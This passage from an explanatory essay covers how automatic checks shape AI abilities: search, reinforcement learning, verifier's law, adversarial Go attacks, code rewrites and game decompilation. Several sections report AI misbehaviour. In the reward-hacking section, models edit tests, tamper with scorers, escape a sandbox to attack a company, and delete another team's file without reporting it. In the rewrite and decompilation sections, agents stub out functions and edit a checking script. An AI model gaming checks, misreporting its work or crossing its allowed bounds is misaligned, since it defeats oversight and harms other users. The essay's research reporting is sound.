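The task suits a model because a record is easy to check. The prompt for rank 30, printed in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, asked Claude for a file with the five coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points. A program can put each x into the equation and see whether the resulting y is a fraction. It can then confirm that the points are independent by computing the regulator, a number that is zero if they aren't. The record page *Rank >= 32* (2026) lists all 32 points for the current curve, so anyone can repeat the check.

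Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) contrasts the 18 years it took to raise the record from 28 to 29 with the three days between the two August records. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the machine started from what people had learned in those 18 years. Quanta Magazine's November article on the race attributes the new records to AI-assisted searches using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. The coefficients of the record curves run to dozens of digits, so a search that tried equations at random would have no realistic chance of finding them, but mathematicians had already worked out which families of curves were worth searching.

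No such search can settle the main open question of whether the rank has an upper limit. A curve of rank 33 would show only that any limit is at least 33.

### How far models look ahead on their own

So far, ordinary software has run the search or checked its results. A reasoning model can also search in its own text, by writing out possible moves and their consequences before it answers. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues examined how well models do this.

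In one study, 27 models played 1,404 games of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where players may put a piece on any empty square. The study used this game because models are less likely to remember it from training than they are to remember chess. For the 14 models that showed their full reasoning, GPT-5 turned each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned. These models looked between 1.00 and 3.48 plies ahead on average. People playing the same game look four to six plies ahead, and further as they improve.

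Models that considered more moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference after controlling for the number of moves considered. The models seemed not to use their deeper analysis when choosing a move. For every model tested, a formula that scored only the position after each first move predicted the model's choices better than one that used the whole search tree.

Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the move a model had chosen changed its decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

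The comparison with people is indirect, because researchers inferred human players' search depth from their moves. The tests also covered a single game, and the analysis left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning. It may be sensible for a model to rely less on its deeper analysis, because its picture of the board gets less reliable with every imagined move. A chess program avoids this problem by updating the board exactly each time. For a task that needs deep search, a model will probably do better by writing or calling a search program than by searching in its own text, just as it does better at long multiplication with a calculator.

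### Where search fails

Without a checker, extra attempts produce more answers but no way to choose among them. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They found that leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's own entry did better, but experts soon found possible gaps in one of the six proofs the company thought likely to be right. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their answers are still hard to judge, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* restricts its benchmark of open problems to those whose solutions a program can verify.

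In the sciences, a checker that judges theories by their fit with the evidence can reject the right answer. Patel gives the example of Copernicus in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits but assumed the orbits were circles, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older system, which had the Earth at the centre. An automatic search that kept whichever theory predicted best would have discarded the better idea. Kepler made Copernicus's system accurate decades later by replacing the circles with ellipses.

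Some checks are reliable but slow. If one new alloy in a thousand works and each test takes a day, a laboratory that tests one at a time needs nearly three years for a 63% chance of success. A fast but imperfect checker can be very useful in such cases. Software that passes every good alloy and 1% of the bad ones would cut a thousand candidates to about 11, which the laboratory could test in under two weeks. Physicists sometimes lack even a slow test. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if a theory looked right, an experiment would still have to confirm it.

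A fast and perfect checker doesn't help if the space is too large and a near miss looks the same as a complete failure. A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 100 tries. FunSearch had this kind of partial feedback, because a set of 490 points scored higher than one of 480. Proofs allow some too, since a mathematician or a model can split a theorem into smaller claims and have Lean check each one separately, although they first have to find a useful way to split it.

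Designers of encryption deliberately ensure that a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it is to the right key. Anyone who has a message and its encrypted form can check a guessed key instantly, but a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, just as a key with every digit wrong does. A 128-digit binary key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

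## Practice against an automatic check

Searching for an answer doesn't make a program better at the next problem, because the search doesn't change the program. Practice through reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, so the model keeps the skill and can use it later on problems that nobody can score.

Practice is also the main way for a model to outperform the people it learned from, although imitation and human judgement can help to some extent.

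### Imitation without the scattered mistakes

Suppose a chess player choosing among five moves picks the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. A model that predicts this player perfectly gives the moves the same probabilities, so if it samples from them, it also picks the best move 40% of the time. If it always chooses the most likely move instead, it picks the best one every time.

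Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. The best move in the example has a probability of 64% at τ = 0.5 and 93% at τ = 0.25, and its probability approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small neural networks, with 50 million weights each, to predict the next move from a written list of the moves so far, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. These ratings are modest, since new players on Lichess start at 1500.

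Each network then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish. With τ close to zero, the network limited to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 93% against the best players it had learned from. The network limited to 1300 also reached a higher rating than the players it had learned from, but the one limited to 1500 did not.

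At temperature τ = 1, a model that copies several teachers can't beat the best of them, because it performs like their average. Lower temperatures work like a majority vote, which can also combine the teachers' different strengths. Suppose five players each know the best move in a different fifth of all positions and guess at random among five moves everywhere else. Each player finds the best move 36% of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and four are guessing, so a model trained on all five gives the best move a probability of 36% and each other move 16%. If the model always chooses the likeliest move, it always plays the best one.

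In real games, the network limited to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at τ = 1 and 29.6% with τ near zero. Lowering τ raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder differently, so a vote removes many of the blunders.

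A vote can't remove a mistake that is more common than the best move. Suppose a tempting capture loses the queen two moves later, and players choose it 45% of the time and the best move 35% of the time. A model that always picks the likeliest move makes the capture every time, so here it does worse than the players it copied.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because stronger players' moves vary less, so voting has less to correct. They did find less variety in games with higher rating limits, but could measure it only in positions that came up often. Another possibility is that a rating of about 1500 is the best a network of this size can reach without a board. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

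### Learning from people's judgements

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. If the quality of a writer's summaries follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who can pick out that summary can use it to train a model towards a higher standard, even if the reader couldn't have written it.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Nisan Stiennon used this idea to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is

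1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to get high scores from the reward model.

In 61% of comparisons, people preferred this model's summaries to those the posts' authors had written. For a model about nine times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Reddit users write these summaries casually, so they were easy to beat. But the larger model had learned from the same kind of summaries, so the difference between the models came from the judgements.

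The experiment also showed how this kind of training can go wrong. When the researchers trained the summarising model to raise the reward model's score with little constraint, the score kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. The reward model predicted people's preferences imperfectly, and the summarising model had learned to exploit its errors.

Human judgement also limits this method directly, because somebody has to tell which of two answers is better. This is not a problem when people's opinions determine the right answer, but few people can judge two long proofs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans, assuming that nothing fundamental stops AI at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as systems further surpass their supervisors, so they plan to use AI to help people judge.

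### Practice at scale

In a game like Go, the rules decide who won, so nobody has to judge. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. Before each move, the program searched ahead with the help of its neural network. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search chose and the eventual winner. Because the search looks further ahead, its choice is usually a little better than the network's first guess. Learning to predict that move improves the network, and the better network improves the next search.

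AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

Language models practise on problems with an answer key or a set of tests. For example, a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each attempt more or less probable according to how far its score is above or below the average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the right attempts with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of the wrong ones with a weight of 0.25.

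If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. When a model succeeds with probability p, the average squared push is p(1 − p), the same expression that measures chance in forecasting. It is largest when the model succeeds half the time and almost zero when the model nearly always fails. If a problem has a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success to learn from. Developers therefore need many hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

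This kind of training needs the answer key only during practice. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* contrasts it with AlphaEvolve, which needs a checker for the problem it is solving. Without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. But a model that has practised on thousands of such problems can attempt a new one with no key. According to the post, practice also teaches a model to notice its own mistakes, because correcting them earns a higher score.

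### Verifier's law and its conditions

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this into verifier's law. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. The table applies them to a mathematics problem with an answer key and to a new diet, one of Wei's examples of a task that is hard to verify.

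| Wei's condition | Mathematics problem with an answer key | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people value weight, energy and long life differently |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with a separate group of volunteers for each |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, although bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer | Poorly, because people differ and don't always keep to diets |
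| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | Only by averaging right and wrong answers over many attempts | Yes, on any agreed measure of health |

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a shorter version of Wei's conditions, quoted in Willison (2025). He says a model can practise a task if the setting is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start again after a failure, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. The last two conditions largely overlap with Wei's, but Wei takes the first for granted. For example, an agent negotiating with a real supplier gets a clear result, the price, but can't go back and try a different opening offer on the same person. It could practise on a simulated supplier, but it would then learn what works on the simulation, which may not work on a real supplier.

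The law fits models' strength in programming and mathematics. Software can run a program's tests in seconds on thousands of machines at once, and it can check mathematical answers against a key or proofs with Lean. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is slow, but once a developer has written good tests, checking each new attempt is quick. Wei expects AI to become much stronger at tasks with such checks than at others.

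But this doesn't prove that verifiability is the cause. Pretraining text also contains a lot of mathematics and code, and developers have strong commercial reasons to work on programming. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so we can't tell from this record how quickly AI would have solved them.

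Wei's law also accounts too little for difficulty. Five-digit products and guesses at an encryption key are both easy to check, but leading models still get the products wrong without written steps, and practice doesn't help them guess the key. The law excludes impossible tasks, but we often can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible. Its firmest prediction, that AI will solve every solvable task that meets all five conditions, is hard to refute because someone can always say that an unsolved task was impossible or needed more time.

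### When checking is harder than producing

Wei's law is about tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to produce, but Wei also gives cases where checking is as hard or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a minute, but checking whether it works takes much longer.

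Checking is especially hard when a claim covers every possible case. A programmer can write a web server in a week, but confirming that it is secure requires showing that no input an attacker might send would compromise it. Passing a thousand tests shows only that those thousand inputs are safe. An AI system trying to hide a weakness would have to fool the checker in only one place.

One reply is that the producer should supply the evidence along with the answer. It is hard to confirm that a large number has exactly two prime factors, but someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can hand over the primes. A buyer can likewise reject any program whose security is too hard to establish. People can usually confirm a reported security hole quickly, so a second AI system could look for holes and people would only have to check its reports.

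This helps when a claim can be settled by a short proof or a single counterexample. It helps less when the second system finds nothing, because the program may be safe or the search may have been poor. Some claims have no short proof, so a rule that accepts only easily checked answers would reject some good ones.

### Whether the skill carries over

Most work has no automatic check, so the usefulness of practicing on checkable problems depends on how well the skill transfers to other work. Reasoning models, which developers train heavily on checkable problems, brought a jump in scores on Leelawat and Griffin's open-ended detective cases. The Center for AI Safety tests agents on projects from freelance websites, where no program can decide whether a client would accept the result. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, the share of projects that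 the best agents completed successfully rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year.

Both results are indirect evidence, because developers also improved pretraining and other parts of their models over the same period, and nobody compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on checkable problems.

By early 2026, language models had practised on huge numbers of mathematics problems with known final answers, yet most of the proofs they confidently offered in the First Proof challenge were wrong. Practice had made them good at reaching answers, but they still could not reliably judge their own arguments.

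Transfer is probably best where a model can split the work into parts and create a check for each one. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of a model that writes its own tests from a user's instructions and then searches for code that passes them. If the model has misunderstood the instructions, the tests will contain the same misunderstanding and the code will pass. A company that asks for a list of customers who "left last year" may get code that passes every test but includes anyone who bought nothing that year, even customers with two-year contracts.

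### Passing the check without doing the task

A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

A small amount of cheating can spread quickly in training. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a coding problem pass 20% of the time, but in 1 attempt out of 100 it edits the tests so that they always pass. A developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to produce more like them. If honest work doesn't improve, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two pass rates, 100% to 20%, or five. The share of attempts in which the model cheats rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86% over four rounds.

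If the developer adds a detector that catches 90% of the edited tests, cheating passes 10% of the time. That is half as often as honest work, so training eliminates cheating. But if the problem is so hard that honest work succeeds only 1% of the time, cheating still passes ten times as often and replaces honest work. As with search, hard problems need much better checks than easy ones.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that grades the work. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which cheated less. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the cheating, although one pair of models can't show how general the effect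 is. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that in 72% of these cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning included a justification.

CyberScoop reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found no relation between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and that its researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. When users challenged the models, fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong.

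The security company Gray Swan published the widest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 simulated environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

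| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences between neighbouring models mean little, because each figure rests on few runs. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is likely the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

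The rate of cheating depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 also did well on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, but it cheated 11% of the time. IT Brew reports that the next-best model cheated 39% of the time and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. MIRI notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

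Even the lowest cheating rates matter for agents that work all day. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But Gray Swan's scenarios are built to tempt models to cheat, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower.

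Cheating on a checkable task can also spread beyond it. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. In August, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

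### Holes in the strongest Go programs

Go meets all of Wei's and Karpathy's conditions, and the score can't be faked because the rules decide who wins. The programs that learned Go by self-play are far stronger than any person, but they still have weaknesses that an amateur can understand.

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has an empty point next to it, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. In a cyclic attack, the attacker lets a Go program build a group that closes into a ring, then surrounds it. The program doesn't react until it's too late to save the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found the attack by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One of the researchers, a strong player, then learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat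 several superhuman programs.

An attacker can learn to beat KataGo without being good at Go, by playing against a frozen copy of it and learning whatever moves make that copy lose. KataGo can partly compensate by examining more moves before each turn. *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls the number of moves examined the visit count. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, but an improved version of the attack could beat it even at ten million.

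Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none held.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its self-play, starting with 0.08% of games. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which took only 8% of the computing used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits.
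- They also replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, a design closer to a language model's. It lost to cyclic attacks too.

The last result matters because every program previously known to have the weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt, used the older type of network, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Since the older network can no longer explain the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. Practice improves a program only in the situations that come up during practice, and a program that plays only an opponent with its own habits rarely sees a ring-shaped group under attack, so its misjudgement of such groups goes uncorrected.

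Most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, warned against reading much into which variation an attacker happens to find. The variations look almost alike to a person, and someone who has learned to defend against one can handle the others, but the programs seem to have learned each defence separately.

A different attack tricked KataGo into giving away two stones that it then couldn't legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

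Developers of language models now use similar contests to protect models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model practises writing such attacks and another practises resisting them. The attacker gets no reward for invalid attacks. The defenders' resistance to attacks not used in training rose almost steadily, but the attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as Go programs settle into habits. Training each attacker against several defenders produced more varied attacks. Go programs that had learned to resist familiar attacks still lost to newly trained attackers, so resisting familiar attacks isn't enough.

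## Whole jobs that mix these properties

A language model can be better than a person at most parts of a job and still do the whole job worse, because the parts depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer set out the argument in 1993, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. Suppose each part of a job has a quality between 0 and 1, and a fault in one part spoils the rest. The quality of the whole is then

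q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This is the arithmetic of compounding error, except that the parts now differ in quality. Take a job with five parts:

| Who does the work | Quality of parts 1 to 4 | Quality of part 5 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Machine | 0.99 each | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Machine for parts 1 to 4, person for part 5 | 0.99 each | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Making the machine perfect at the four parts it already does well would raise its result only from 0.29 to 0.30. It would match the person if it instead reached about 0.61 on the fifth part. The formula also implies that the remaining human work becomes more valuable as machines take over the rest. If the person's work on part 5 improves from 0.8 to 0.9, the result for the whole job rises by about 0.07 when a person does everything and by about 0.10 when the machine does the other four parts.

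A study of storytelling shows the difference between adding up the scores for each part of a job and multiplying them. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the study, in which Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models. They scored five aspects of coherence, such as how long characters stay in the story. On the ordinary average, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. On the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so drops more when one of them is low, people scored 0.37 and the best models 0.32. Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.32 on the ordinary average to 0.06 on the geometric mean.

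Lappin also reports that a large model had beaten people at almost every test of grammatical agreement in complicated sentences, so weak grammar probably doesn't explain the gap. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, and newer ones may have closed the gap. Coherence is only part of what makes a story good.

Kremer's formula underestimates performance on the whole job when something, such as a second attempt or a good reviewer, can make up for a weak part. An employer can also change the job. An insurer that replaces telephone claims with an online form no longer needs a machine that can calm an upset caller.

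### Rewriting a program

Rewriting an existing program in another programming language suits language models very well. The old program defines what the new one should do, its tests can check the result, and many copies of a model can work on different files at the same time.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks, many of which Rust's compiler would have rejected. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, supervised the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also owns Bun, so it benefits from the story.

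Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three, agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 agents worked at once, and together they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

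This code did not compile at first. The agents divided the roughly 16,000 compiler errors among themselves, then worked through Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones ran on the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, although nobody timed such a team. The 11 days also exclude later work, including 11 rounds of security review after the team adopted the new code. Eight weeks later, the public release was still a preview, though Anthropic's Claude Code already used it.

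Sumner's job was to notice when the process was going wrong. When the agents first shared one copy of the code, they began to undo each other's work within minutes. When told to make everything compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

The Rust version passed every test but still had 19 known faults that the Zig version did not. In one case, Zig ran the code inside a debugging check in every version of the program, but Rust removed the check from the released version, along with the useful work inside it. In another, an agent left in a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The team fixed all 19 faults. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

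GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub of Microsoft drove most of the work, with support from a team. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Toub estimated that the work took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

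The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 batches of changes, which went through automated tests and human review. This took longer than Bun's rewrite, but users tried each piece while the work continued and could find faults that the tests had missed.

A rewrite of this kind reuses decisions that people made years ago. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou compares the oddities in old code to scar tissue, because many of them fix problems that customers once had. Danjou, who can't write Rust, supervised a translation into the language with about a month of review. The port kept the old behaviour and the tests, so nobody had to rediscover those fixes.

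According to Engineer's Codex, agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, and new software is harder than rewrites. A company designing a new product has no old version to compare it with, and people often learn what they want only by trying something they don't like.

### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games start with less than GitHub or Bun did, because they have the finished program but not the source code, the readable text its programmers wrote. But they can check their version perfectly by compiling it and comparing the result with the original.

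Maurice Heumann didn't use this check at first when rebuilding the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that after a month the agents had written very readable code that did the wrong things. They had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts. A reviewing agent didn't stop this because it had no objective standard to apply, and its verdicts were influenced by the comments in which the other agents justified their changes.

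Heumann then switched to the compiler that had built the original game and wrote a script that compared each function with the original, byte by byte. The agents tried to get around the script by copying in low-level instructions and by editing it to skip their functions, so he blocked both. With a reliable check, even cheap models that had produced very bad work became useful. After almost two more months, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched exactly. Heumann believes that the other 16% also behave correctly, but the script can't confirm it.

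The change from the first month to the third is good evidence that a checker helps, because the game and the person in charge stayed the same. Heumann also improved the agents' instructions, however, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that it does little harm in this work when a model makes things up, because the agent can keep trying until the bytes match.

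*Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that volunteers took more than six years to rebuild *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and finished with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with Heumann's three months is rough because the volunteers matched the whole program exactly and worked without capable models for most of those years.

The byte-by-byte check covers only part of what these hobbyists want. Luke Street ran decomp.dev, a site that ranked projects by the percentage matched. He told the community that its main purpose was research into how the games work, as GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* adds that unguided models can write code that compiles to the right bytes but would never pass for the original developers' work. Street closed the ranking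 in October 2026 because people were using AI to raise the percentage for its own sake. Agents had become very good at matching the bytes but still needed guidance to write code that people can learn from.

### Advising one client for months

A financial adviser's work lacks most of the properties that helped the agents in these projects. Suppose a retired woman asks for investments that pay a steady income. She mostly wants to avoid ever asking her children for money, but she doesn't say so, and the adviser works it out from how she talks about a neighbour. A model may know the tax rules better than the adviser, compare every fund on the market and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but none of this helps if it misunderstands what she wants.

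Practice is hard to arrange because the results come late. Suppose good advice turns out well 60% of the time and mediocre advice 50% of the time. The developer needs about 200 outcomes from each adviser for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If each client makes five decisions a year with a clear result, collecting 200 outcomes takes 40 years with one client or one year with 40 clients. The developer also can't restart a client's life to see how other advice would have worked.

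Asking clients to rate each meeting would give quicker feedback, but clients can judge more easily whether an adviser was pleasant than whether the advice was sound. A model trained on such ratings could learn to reassure people, much as the model trained on summaries learned to exploit errors in its reward model.

A human adviser would not necessarily do better, since advisers learn from the same late and noisy results. Research beginning with Meehl found that simple formulas often beat experts in such conditions. For a client with ordinary needs, a model that always recommends low-cost, diversified investments might outperform many advisers. Human advisers have the greatest advantage when a client's situation is unusual or the stated goal is not the real one, but that advantage will be hard to measure.

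### Scoring a task

Ratings of whole tasks go out of date quickly, but the properties of a task change more slowly than the models do. An earlier project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, was meant to measure how long machines took to go from beginner to expert. It switched to comparing advantages and disadvantages, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. In this table, "yes" means the property favours a language model on the task, and "neutral" means it makes little difference to the result.

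| Task | Speed | Memory | Precision | Sensing | Exhaustive search | Cheap practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a well-tested program | Yes: copies can take separate files | Partly: the model knows both languages, but a big program won't fit in its context window | Yes: the compiler catches many slips | Neutral: the old code is in plain view | Yes: agents can retry until the tests pass | Yes: tests score attempts automatically |
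| Prove a stated theorem in Lean | Partly: copies can try different routes, but each proof's steps depend on each other | Yes: methods from distant fields may help | Yes: Lean checks every step | Neutral: the statement is complete | Yes: Lean rejects every invalid proof | Yes: Lean scores each attempt |
| Find the relevant emails among 20,000 | Yes: copies can read separate emails | Partly: a link between distant emails is easy to miss | Partly: one standard applies to all, but close cases vary | Partly: models infer unstated facts, but not private jokes | No: no program can confirm relevance | Partly: lawyers have labelled emails in past cases |
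| Forecast political events | Partly: fresh news helps, but seconds don't matter | Yes: past frequencies are useful | Partly: averaging steadies the probabilities | Partly: weak clues add up, if someone published them | No: the outcome comes too late | Partly: past events give scores, but news can leak the answer |
| Write a short story | Neutral: readers don't need it in seconds | Partly: wide reading helps, but can make the plot predictable | Neutral: no wording is uniquely right | Partly: the model has to guess how readers will feel | No: no program recognises a good story | Partly: readers can compare stories, but slowly |
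| Advise one client for months | Neutral: the client sets the pace | Partly: it knows the rules, but needs notes about the client | Partly: it helps with sums, not with choosing goals | No: much of the evidence never reaches the model | No: nothing can check a plan in advance | No: results take years and nobody can start again |

Counting the "yes" entries in a row is a poor way to use the table, because one "no" can outweigh the rest if the job depends on it. A better way to score a new task is to divide it into parts, score each one, and ask whether a person can take over any part that scores badly. The scores also don't measure how well people do the task. Forecasting has only one "yes", but the best systems do about as well as the best human forecasters, who lack the same information.

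### Three tests of real work

Three tests try to measure how well models do paid work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is rated better than or as good as the expert's.

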